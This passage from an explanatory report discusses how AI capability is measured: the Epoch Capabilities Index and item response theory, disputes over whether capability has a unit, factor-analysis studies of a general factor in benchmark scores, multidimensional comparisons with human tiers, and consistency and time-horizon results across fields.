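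A weighted average can't easily compare models released years apart, because replacing a saturated benchmark changes what the average measures. Artificial Analysis therefore launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 of its existing index. The Progress Index uses item response theory to make these comparisons possible.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so Epoch has to choose both. GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.65 in the paper, but Epoch's current scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

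The selection of benchmarks has much the same effect as setting weights, although nobody sets them by hand in this method. Standard item response theory uses the answers to individual questions, but these are unavailable for many AI benchmarks, so Epoch treats each benchmark as if it were one question. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore give it about twice the influence, even though the questions and answers had not changed. Models that are good at mathematics and coding will score higher on an index built mostly from mathematics and coding tests, whichever formula combines the scores.

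Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula assumes one number can capture capability, "which is of course not the case". They chose the formula for its simplicity, and it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of results. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

### Order and distance

An index of this kind gives the order of models more reliably than the distances between them. A model that scores 88% is ahead of one that scores 27% on any curve that rises with capability, but the index puts them 3 units apart only because it uses a logistic curve. On that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% each represent about one unit of progress. If scores instead rose with capability in a straight line, the first rise would represent about eight times as much progress as the second.

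The data do not show clearly which curve is right. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique of such scales, Gregory Lewis (2026) cites a comparison from Epoch's method paper in which the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% accounted for 86.8%. Lewis considers the choice between them a fairly minor problem, because it changes individual gaps much more than the overall trend. He sees a more serious problem in the assumption that all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape, which the formula can only shift and stretch. Without that assumption, the scores can still rank models but cannot show how far apart they are.

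Claims that AI progress is accelerating depend on the distances between scores. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. However, when the researchers applied the same method to artificial data without any acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. It also assumes that an acceleration starts at a single moment, but Epoch AI notes that a real one might be more gradual.

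Lewis suggests that a change in the tests could have produced the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. He calculates that the slopes of these benchmarks are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the index gradually became more of a reasoning test, models that had improved mainly at reasoning would seem to have improved faster overall.

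Ho and colleagues cite a similar change in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as evidence that the acceleration is real. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and in 2024 they may have begun doubling every four. Lewis replies that METR's measure also joins a set of short, simple tasks to a set of longer ones with a steeper slope, so both measures could contain the same distortion. He rightly calls his case "far from conclusive", because newer tests would also show steeper slopes if the formula had correctly separated the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the models. Refitting the index with the same mix of subjects before and after 2024 would be a fairer test, although Lewis warns that using fewer benchmarks would make an already sparse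 data set noisier.

### Does capability have a unit?

The underlying dispute is whether a unit of capability means anything. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis compares this to asking whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same size as the step from 130 to 145. Those steps are equal only because the designers of IQ tests made the scale that way.

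People's impressions of actual models do not clearly support Epoch's description. Epoch estimated in its method paper that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers suggested that several releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump less noticeable, or that they had too few scores for the older models. Both explanations are plausible, but if the estimate can differ this much from people's impressions without counting against the scale, "equally impressive" is a weak definition.

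A unit of capability has an exact meaning in the simplest version of item response theory, where all slopes are equal and each additional unit multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every test. The ECI allows slopes to differ, so the multiplier varies by test. A 10-point gain roughly doubles the odds of success on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, but multiplies them by about eight on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Even with equal slopes, the unit would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may not be proportional to anything a regulator or buyer cares about.

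Another approach ties the index to a quantity that already has a unit, such as time. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. This is good evidence that combining tests adds useful information, at least for predicting results on software tasks.

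Expressing capability as a time horizon does not make hours a natural unit of capability. According to Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings, which sounds much more reasonable, but the measurements don't determine which scale to use. Lewis compares this to the early history of thermometers, when mercury and alcohol expanded slightly differently and nobody could say which gave the true temperature. Physicists eventually developed a theory that settled the question, but AI researchers do not yet have a comparable theory of capability.

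A score without a unit can still rank models, which is enough for a rule that applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5. But a rule that takes effect when progress doubles in speed needs a unit, so that a given difference in score represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

### When the order is unreliable too

Item response theory can also rank models in the wrong order if the data are poor. In human testing, thousands of people may answer each of several hundred questions. AI benchmarks often have many more questions and far fewer test-takers, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of the bell curve that standard methods often assume.

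*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. It generated artificial test results from realistic question difficulties and model abilities taken from six widely used benchmarks. Because these true values were known, the study could check whether an estimation method recovered them. Under 18,000 sets of conditions, it tested four methods, including a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had proposed for AI data.

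The traditional methods sometimes took too long to be practical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle that size gave unreliable model rankings and unreliable estimates for individual questions when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

These results don't transfer directly to the ECI, which uses about 50 benchmarks rather than thousands of questions and doesn't assume that capability follows a bell curve. But the ECI covers only about 200 models, and most have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Epoch publishes a range of plausible values for each model, which shows how much uncertainty comes from limited and noisy scores. Epoch calculates this range assuming the formula is correct, so the range would not reveal an error in the shape of the curve or an unbalanced choice of benchmarks.

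CAISI also used item response theory to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months. Any organisation that relies on the method can run a check like the one by Jiang and colleagues on its own data. It would generate artificial scores for the same number of models, with the same entries missing from the table, and see how often the method ranked the models correctly. If the method often misordered models that were truly 5 points apart, the organisation would know not to base a decision on a 5-point difference.

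## Do AI test scores vary along one dimension, and why?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one capability score, which works well only if results on different benchmarks largely rise and fall together. Since 2023, several research groups have checked whether they do, mostly with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to work out how many dimensions a table of scores contains. Nearly every study has found one large dimension, but researchers disagree about how many smaller ones there are and why the large one exists.

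### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first of these studies and covered 29 language models and 27 tasks. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the largest model had about 1,300 times as many as the smallest. The correlation between scores on a pair of tasks averaged 0.56.

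Burnell and colleagues chose three factors, using a rule that balances accuracy against simplicity. Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next piece of a text, which language models learn to do first. The researchers concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic".

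They had very little data for that conclusion. The three-factor model reached only 0.70 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly. But comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so there could still be a general factor above all three, as there was above Thurstone's primary abilities.

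A year later, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many were slight variations on one another, so they removed close matches to avoid counting nearly the same model many times. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Two larger samples that kept more of the near-copies gave very similar results.

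Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to reflect four broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they could not get an acceptable fit with these four. The scores did fit a general factor plus one smaller factor that combined reading with specialist knowledge. The tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance overall. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people.

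The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came almost entirely from four tasks that measured raw text prediction, and the second study included no such tasks. Without them, Burnell and colleagues would have found only two factors, comprehension and reasoning, which correlate moderately.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure that it should be called intelligence. A high score might show achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that a model acquired in training, rather than a capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. They could not tell the two apart from their data, just as high marks in every subject don't show whether a pupil crammed for the exams or worked out the answers on the spot.

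### Newer models

Later work has mostly confirmed that scores rise together. Epoch AI compared more than a dozen benchmarks in its database using rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

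This small difference makes it harder to say what any one benchmark measures. As Kearns explains, psychologists expect two tests of mathematics to correlate more strongly with each other than with a test of history. If a mathematics benchmark correlates about equally with all other benchmarks, its scores are weak evidence that a model has mathematical ability in particular.

The correlations are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over all pairs is much more reliable than any single correlation, but it may still overstate how closely benchmarks agree when comparing current models. Epoch notes that its results for one benchmark range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two models in the same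 order.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than their counterparts in a random dataset of the same size. Only one factor met this criterion. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

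A factor can only reflect the tests that researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten recent models three puzzles adapted from human neuropsychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which figure completes a grid. The models' combined results on the three puzzles correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their results on the picture version of the matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Visual reasoning may therefore be largely separate from what standard benchmarks measure, but ten models are too few to be sure. The true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

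### When two statistical tests disagree

Many leaderboards now list benchmarks based on paid work beside exam-style ones, which suggests to buyers that the two kinds measure different abilities. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether they do, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard then listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning or effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and the main analysis used the 96 that had results on all twelve benchmarks.

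Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic". GDPval compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks in a computer terminal. In the other two, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, a model uses software tools to help simulated customers. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before collecting the data, and reported that two failed.

The first part of the study looked for separate factors in the table of scores. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after Zhu removed the effect of release date, so by the rule set in advance, the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

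Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploration. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did some other benchmarks. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. "Economic ability" would therefore be a poor name for this factor, which Zhu describes as reflecting realistic work and multi-step tasks.

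In the second part, a program predicted each model's score on one economic benchmark from its scores on the other eleven. It did this in two ways, first using a simple average of the eleven scores and then using three factors extracted from them. Each time, the program was fitted to four fifths of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, repeating this until every model had a prediction.

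Zhu's main results used ridge regression, a linear method that predicts scores from a weighted sum of the inputs. The simple average accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors for 81%. The average squared difference between predicted and actual scores was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the simple average, a reduction of about a sixth (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Predictions clearly improved for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the result for τ²-Bench was uncertain. A second linear method gave almost the same overall improvement.

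Two other methods, both based on decision trees, gave the opposite result. Decision trees make predictions by sorting models with a series of yes-or-no questions. Using the three factors instead of the average raised the two methods' mean squared errors by 0.23 and 0.18, and the first increase roughly doubled the error. Zhu's plan had not said which method should decide the matter. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made better predictions, and notes that the trees got worse with three inputs and only 96 models.

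The reversal may have another cause. The first factor accounted for only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, so a model's overall level was probably spread across all three factors. A linear method can recover that level by adding the factors, whereas a tree has to approximate the sum with many splits. If this is right, the reversal shows a weakness of trees with small samples and is not evidence for a single dimension. Even so, a small gain that depends on the choice of method needs confirmation on new data.

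#### How both results can be true

The structural and predictive tests have very different thresholds for a second dimension. Parallel analysis measures each component's size by its eigenvalue. With twelve benchmarks on a common scale, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Zhu's first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53, far above the 1.79 it needed to beat random data. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the 1.57 it needed, so it accounted for about 8% of the total variance when it needed 13%.

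That threshold is especially hard to reach when the first component is so large. The other eleven components totaled only 2.47, so the second would have needed almost two thirds of that to pass. The predictive test has no minimum size, so even a small improvement passes if it is consistent enough across models.

Suppose that pupils' marks in twelve subjects depend mostly on how hard they work, but that art and pottery also require a steady hand. In a group of 96 pupils, the effect of steadiness might be too small to appear as a factor. Even so, the overall average and the pottery mark together would predict a pupil's art mark better than the average alone.

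Zhu's predictive result suggests that a single average loses some information about benchmarks of every kind, not just the economic ones. Using three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain across those eight, 0.048, was slightly larger than the average gain for the four economic ones. The result does not prove that the economic benchmarks measure something distinct, because the predictions for each one could draw on the other three. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

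Zhu recommends that people who build benchmarks run both tests. A new benchmark that passes both measures something distinct. If it passes only the predictive test, it and the existing benchmarks share something that a single average misses. If it passes neither, it mostly measures general progress again.

The number of factors also depends on the sample and the rule for counting them. Kearns used parallel analysis on 4,395 models and 19 tests and kept five factors. This was partly because random data produce smaller factors in a large sample, which lowers the threshold for keeping a factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, which Zhu cites, Maimon and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule and found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. A factor that passes a statistical test may still have no clear meaning. Federiakin (2025) warns in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical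 Methodology* that researchers should add factors only after carefully interpreting what the tests have in common.

### Model size

Larger models tend to do better at most tasks, and this alone could produce a general factor. Kearns examined this possibility using results from a public leaderboard for openly available models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The 19 tests were parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor.

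To see how much of the agreement between tests came from model size, Kearns predicted each model's scores from its size alone, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The mean correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

For example, suppose two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other, and each correlates at 0.55 with size. If size were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Subtracting this from 0.64 leaves 0.34. Size also accounts for about 30% of the variance in each test, so we divide by the remaining 70% to get an adjusted correlation of about 0.48.

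Size therefore explains part of the positive manifold in these data, but most of the correlation remains. The remaining mean of 0.48 is about as high as the average correlation between human cognitive tests, which Ilić and Gignac put at 0.45 to 0.50.

Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". The main evidence is a new statistical model that includes the AI models' size. In it, the largest factor accounts for 41% of the shared variance instead of 72%, and the second for 36%. But the new statistical model also replaces the straight-line relationship between capability and scores with an S-shaped curve. With the curve but without size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The curve alone was therefore enough to produce the drop from 72% to 41%, so the comparison does not show that size was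 responsible.

Kearns also says that the analysis cannot establish causes. Even if size accounted for the entire factor, at least two explanations would remain. Additional parameters might increase one general ability that helps with every task, or they might separately improve a model's memory, vocabulary and arithmetic. Either would make scores rise with size.

### Release date

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu examined release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in models' scores on the first factor. To remove its effect, Zhu predicted each benchmark score from release date and analysed how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. This tests whether models that score higher than expected for their release date in one area also do so in others.

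Krakauer made the same kind of adjustment with 19 models and five benchmarks. The table compares these results with the adjustment for size.

| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Model size | Mean correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Mean correlation between tests | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
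| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of shared variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 89 separate models | Release date | First factor's share of shared variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The percentages for Krakauer and Zhu have different bases, since total variance includes variation specific to each benchmark and shared variance does not. Zhu's estimate is also imprecise. In the sample of 96, the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, so the true effect could be zero. Still, the point estimates all go in the same direction, and a large general factor or a strong average correlation remains in every case.

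Newer models are better than older ones in most areas, and a single number describes that progress well, so the effect of release date on scores isn't an error. Whether to remove it depends on the comparison. Someone measuring how far models have come since 2020 should keep it. A buyer choosing between models released in the same month should remove it, because every candidate has the same date and only the remaining differences matter.

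### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

Krakauer also calculated the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks for models from three periods. The share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. It fell to 80% over the next six months, and to 64% after September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that capabilities are becoming more specialised, with one group of models better at long chains of reasoning and another better at recalling knowledge.

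The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models, too few to support that interpretation. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so their first component will be large whatever the tests measure. With four unrelated benchmarks, it would account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, so a result of 64% gives almost no evidence of how strong the general factor was.

Krakauer got a different result by starting with the earliest models and adding the others one at a time. The first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, because the growing sample always included old, weak models as well as new, strong ones. Zhu's much larger sample, from July 2026, is a better test of whether the general factor has weakened. Almost two years after the first reasoning models, the first component still accounted for 79% of the variance. The benchmarks differed, so the figures are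 not directly comparable, but there is no sign that the general factor has collapsed.

Krakauer's evidence for smaller groups of abilities has a similar weakness. After Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, the 10 correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. But when five benchmarks have equal weight in a component, removing it produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, because each model's remaining scores must add up to zero.

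Only the pattern of the correlations is informative. The two hardest benchmarks, in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, still correlated positively with each other, and so did the benchmarks for school arithmetic and short programming tasks. This could reflect a difference between reasoning and routine execution, as Krakauer proposes, or simply between hard and easy tests. Part of the pattern was unstable, as the correlation between the two hard benchmarks fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, though each figure comes from a handful of models.

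### One deep ability, or many that improve together?

Scores could rise together because models have one ability that matters for every task, or because developers improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by the researcher Greg Burnham, calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, developers can only increase the single ability, which determines how well a model does even at tasks that seem unrelated. In the contingent world, each ability takes its own work to improve, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that are good at many things.

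A table of scores can look much the same whether models have one general ability or several separate ones. Suppose that training a model in either mathematics or programming has no effect on its performance in the other. If a company spends money on both before every release and gains about ten points in each, mathematics and programming scores will still correlate almost perfectly across its models, because the company's spending raised both.

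Godfrey Thomson's model of the mind also produces a general factor without a general ability, but in his model the tests correlate because they share units. In the contingent world, two benchmarks could draw on entirely separate abilities and still correlate, as long as developers improved both.

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the studies by Zhu and by Haznitrama and colleagues. One likely reason is that the benchmarks were more varied and included video, computer-aided design and a factory-building game. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at computer use and office tasks, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics.

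A colleague of Burnham's recognised Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in the pattern. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on software engineering and on models that carry out tasks on their own, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the deep world, this focus should have made little difference to a model's relative strengths.

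Burnham treats this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It may be weaker still, because many scores were missing and he estimated them from the five models with the most similar results. For a Claude model, those five may often have included other versions of Claude, which would make the family look more distinctive than it was.

Burnham finds the behaviour of developers more persuasive. They spend heavily on specialised training data and on practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if any good training improved everything. But this isn't conclusive either, because developers might buy specialised data and find that its benefits spread widely. He also points to evidence on both sides from the history of AI. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the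 web, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

Some of the 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions. These models scored higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). If instruction tuning caused both differences, it improved one ability while harming another, which would be impossible in a strictly deep world. But the comparison was not an experiment, and the two groups of models also differed in other ways. Few users would care about a slight loss in raw text prediction anyway.

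The cause could also be partly deep and partly contingent. Early training on a huge range of text might give a model a broad ability that helps with almost everything, while later training adds skills that transfer much less. This would produce a large first component and a few small ones that differ between companies, which is roughly what Burnham found.

The distinction matters for forecasts. In the deep world, a gain in one area is a good reason to expect gains elsewhere, including in areas nobody has tested. In the contingent world, models will keep improving in every area only while developers can afford to work on every ability. A sharp cut in spending on one area would slow progress there, even if overall scores continued to rise.

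### A useful summary with an unknown cause

On the benchmarks that leaderboards usually include, one number describes most of the differences among AI models. On some sets of tests, it describes a larger share of the differences than a general factor does among people. The number is more useful for comparing two models when their overall scores are far apart. With a large gap, such as the one between a 2023 model and a 2026 model, the model with the higher overall score will usually do better on almost every benchmark.

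A small gap is much less informative. When Zhu predicted hidden economic scores from a simple average, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Two models with the same average could therefore easily differ by two thirds of a standard deviation on the hidden benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance between a model in the middle of the ranking and one that beats three quarters of the others.

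There is much weaker support for the claim that one general ability causes the correlations. They could also come from many abilities that all improve as models get larger, or from many abilities that developers improve separately. Larger samples of the same kind would give more precise estimates of the correlations but would not distinguish between these explanations.

Federiakin describes two views of measurement that help explain why people move so easily from summarizing scores to inferring a cause. On the causal view, a test measures an ability only if that ability produces the answers, as the length of a table produces the reading on a ruler. On the representative view, a test measures an ability by sampling all its aspects, so a score represents performance over a wide range of questions without implying a single cause. Federiakin argues that benchmark developers mostly rely on the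 representative view, usually without saying so. Someone who then treats the score as the strength of an underlying ability has switched to the causal view without the evidence it requires.

Training experiments could provide that evidence. Researchers could train each of several copies of a model further in a different area, such as mathematics or law, and then test every copy in all areas. If each kind of training raised scores in all areas by similar amounts, a general ability would be the simplest explanation. If the gains stayed mostly within the area of training, the contingent explanation would be more likely.

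Burnham suggests a cheaper check, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not prepared for and see whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what leading models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Developers know what their models were trained on and can also train otherwise identical models on different data, so they are much better placed to find out why the scores rise together.

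## What does a single score fail to show?

One number describes most of the differences among AI models, but it works much worse when the ranking also includes people. The average person solves about 77% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions with four options each, highly educated people from other fields get about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models score high on the science questions and low on the puzzles.

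The Epoch Capabilities Index cannot reproduce both results. Under its formula, the test-taker with the higher capability gets the higher predicted score on every benchmark. If the index places a model above the average person, it wrongly predicts that the model will do better at the puzzles; if below, it wrongly predicts that the person will do better at science. Leaving out the puzzles removes the contradiction, but then "above human level" means only above human level on the remaining tests.

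### Four dimensions and nine human tiers

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, extended the index to four dimensions and added nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that describe how much it depends on each ability. To predict a score, the method multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped curve then converts the result into a score, with the score expected from guessing as the minimum.

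Suppose a person has an ability of 1 in puzzles and −1 in science, and an AI model has the reverse. If a benchmark depends only on puzzle ability, with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the curve predicts a score of 73% for the person and 27% for the model, ignoring guesses. On a benchmark that depends only on science ability, with the same weight and difficulty, the predictions swap.

The method uses compensatory scoring, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. That may be wrong for some tasks. For example, someone who can't read a chart will get a question about it wrong, however good they are at arithmetic. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

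The lab named each dimension after the benchmarks that depended on it most purely. The comparisons with people date from late August 2026.

| Dimension | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Expert science questions, very hard mathematics | Probably above all nine tiers |
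| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy question sets | Unknown, because no recent leading model took the tests |

A four-dimensional model predicted scores much better than a one-dimensional model. The lab compared the log probability each model gave to scores left out of the data. The four-dimensional model's result was about 1,000 units higher, with a standard error of 33, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. This measure doesn't show how many percentage points closer the predictions were.

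The evidence for these particular four dimensions is weaker. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well, and the lab's first attempts produced two different sets of dimensions. To get a single set, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. A four-dimensional version without these assumptions predicted almost as well as the final one, so the assumptions did not create the advantage over one dimension.

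The positions of the human tiers are even less certain. Four of the ten runs of the final version placed them differently but fitted the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best AI models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence but are about to overtake every human tier in agentic capabilities. The data also include no expert scores on the three benchmarks that best define fluid intelligence, so the experts' lead there depends heavily on assuming that they are at least as good as generalists.

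The best model scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, against 81% for experts in the relevant field. The models' lead in science also needs careful interpretation, because every model since 2023 beats the human tiers there, including models that could do very little research. The lab concludes that the tests mostly reward breadth of recall.

### One right answer or sixteen

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on one attempt, which reveals little about whether it would do so every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times.

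On a single attempt, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16. The estimate was 92% of groups for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63% for Claude Opus 5.5, although their single-attempt scores differed by 6.6 percentage points.

Small error rates add up over many attempts, so some drop is inevitable. If Claude Opus 5.5 had made its errors at random, its single-attempt score of 91% would have given it 16 right answers in a row only about 23% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A buyer who tests a model once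 will find the questions it always gets wrong, but may well miss those it gets wrong one time in six.

Requiring consistency swaps only two pairs of neighbouring models in this exam's ranking, so the single-attempt score ranks the models well, but it makes the differences between them look small. A general index can also get the order wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led the company's index in November, while GPT-6.2 Sol ranked below at least four other models. Yet GPT-6.2 Sol was consistently right on 87% of the groups in Humanity's First Exam, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 74%. Claude Fable 5.2 refused a few questions, but counting refusals and technical failures as correct would raise its result only to 77%.

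Visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. People did best on the visual questions, getting 84% right, and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, getting 76% right. The models got 98% right on mathematics and procedures but 83% on visual questions. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people can answer them easily, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models.

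More computation does not fix this weakness. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.

These results don't prove that the models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so models fail more often on the exam than in ordinary use. Individual people, working without calculators, got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, less than the best models. That score is also inflated, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 right answers out of 16.

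### Hours of work in one field, minutes in another

A model's time horizon (how long people take to do tasks that it completes half the time) differs between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure from software to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Individual results were noisy, but together they suggested that horizons were growing in a similar way across fields.

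Time horizons differ much more between domains in their length than in their growth rate. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle four-hour software tasks would manage only about two to six minutes of visual computer use. If horizons double every four to seven months, that gap equals roughly two to four years of progress.

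Some other tasks are easier for AI systems than for people. Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its measurements mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. There are therefore no good estimates of how much the newest models' time horizons differ between fields.

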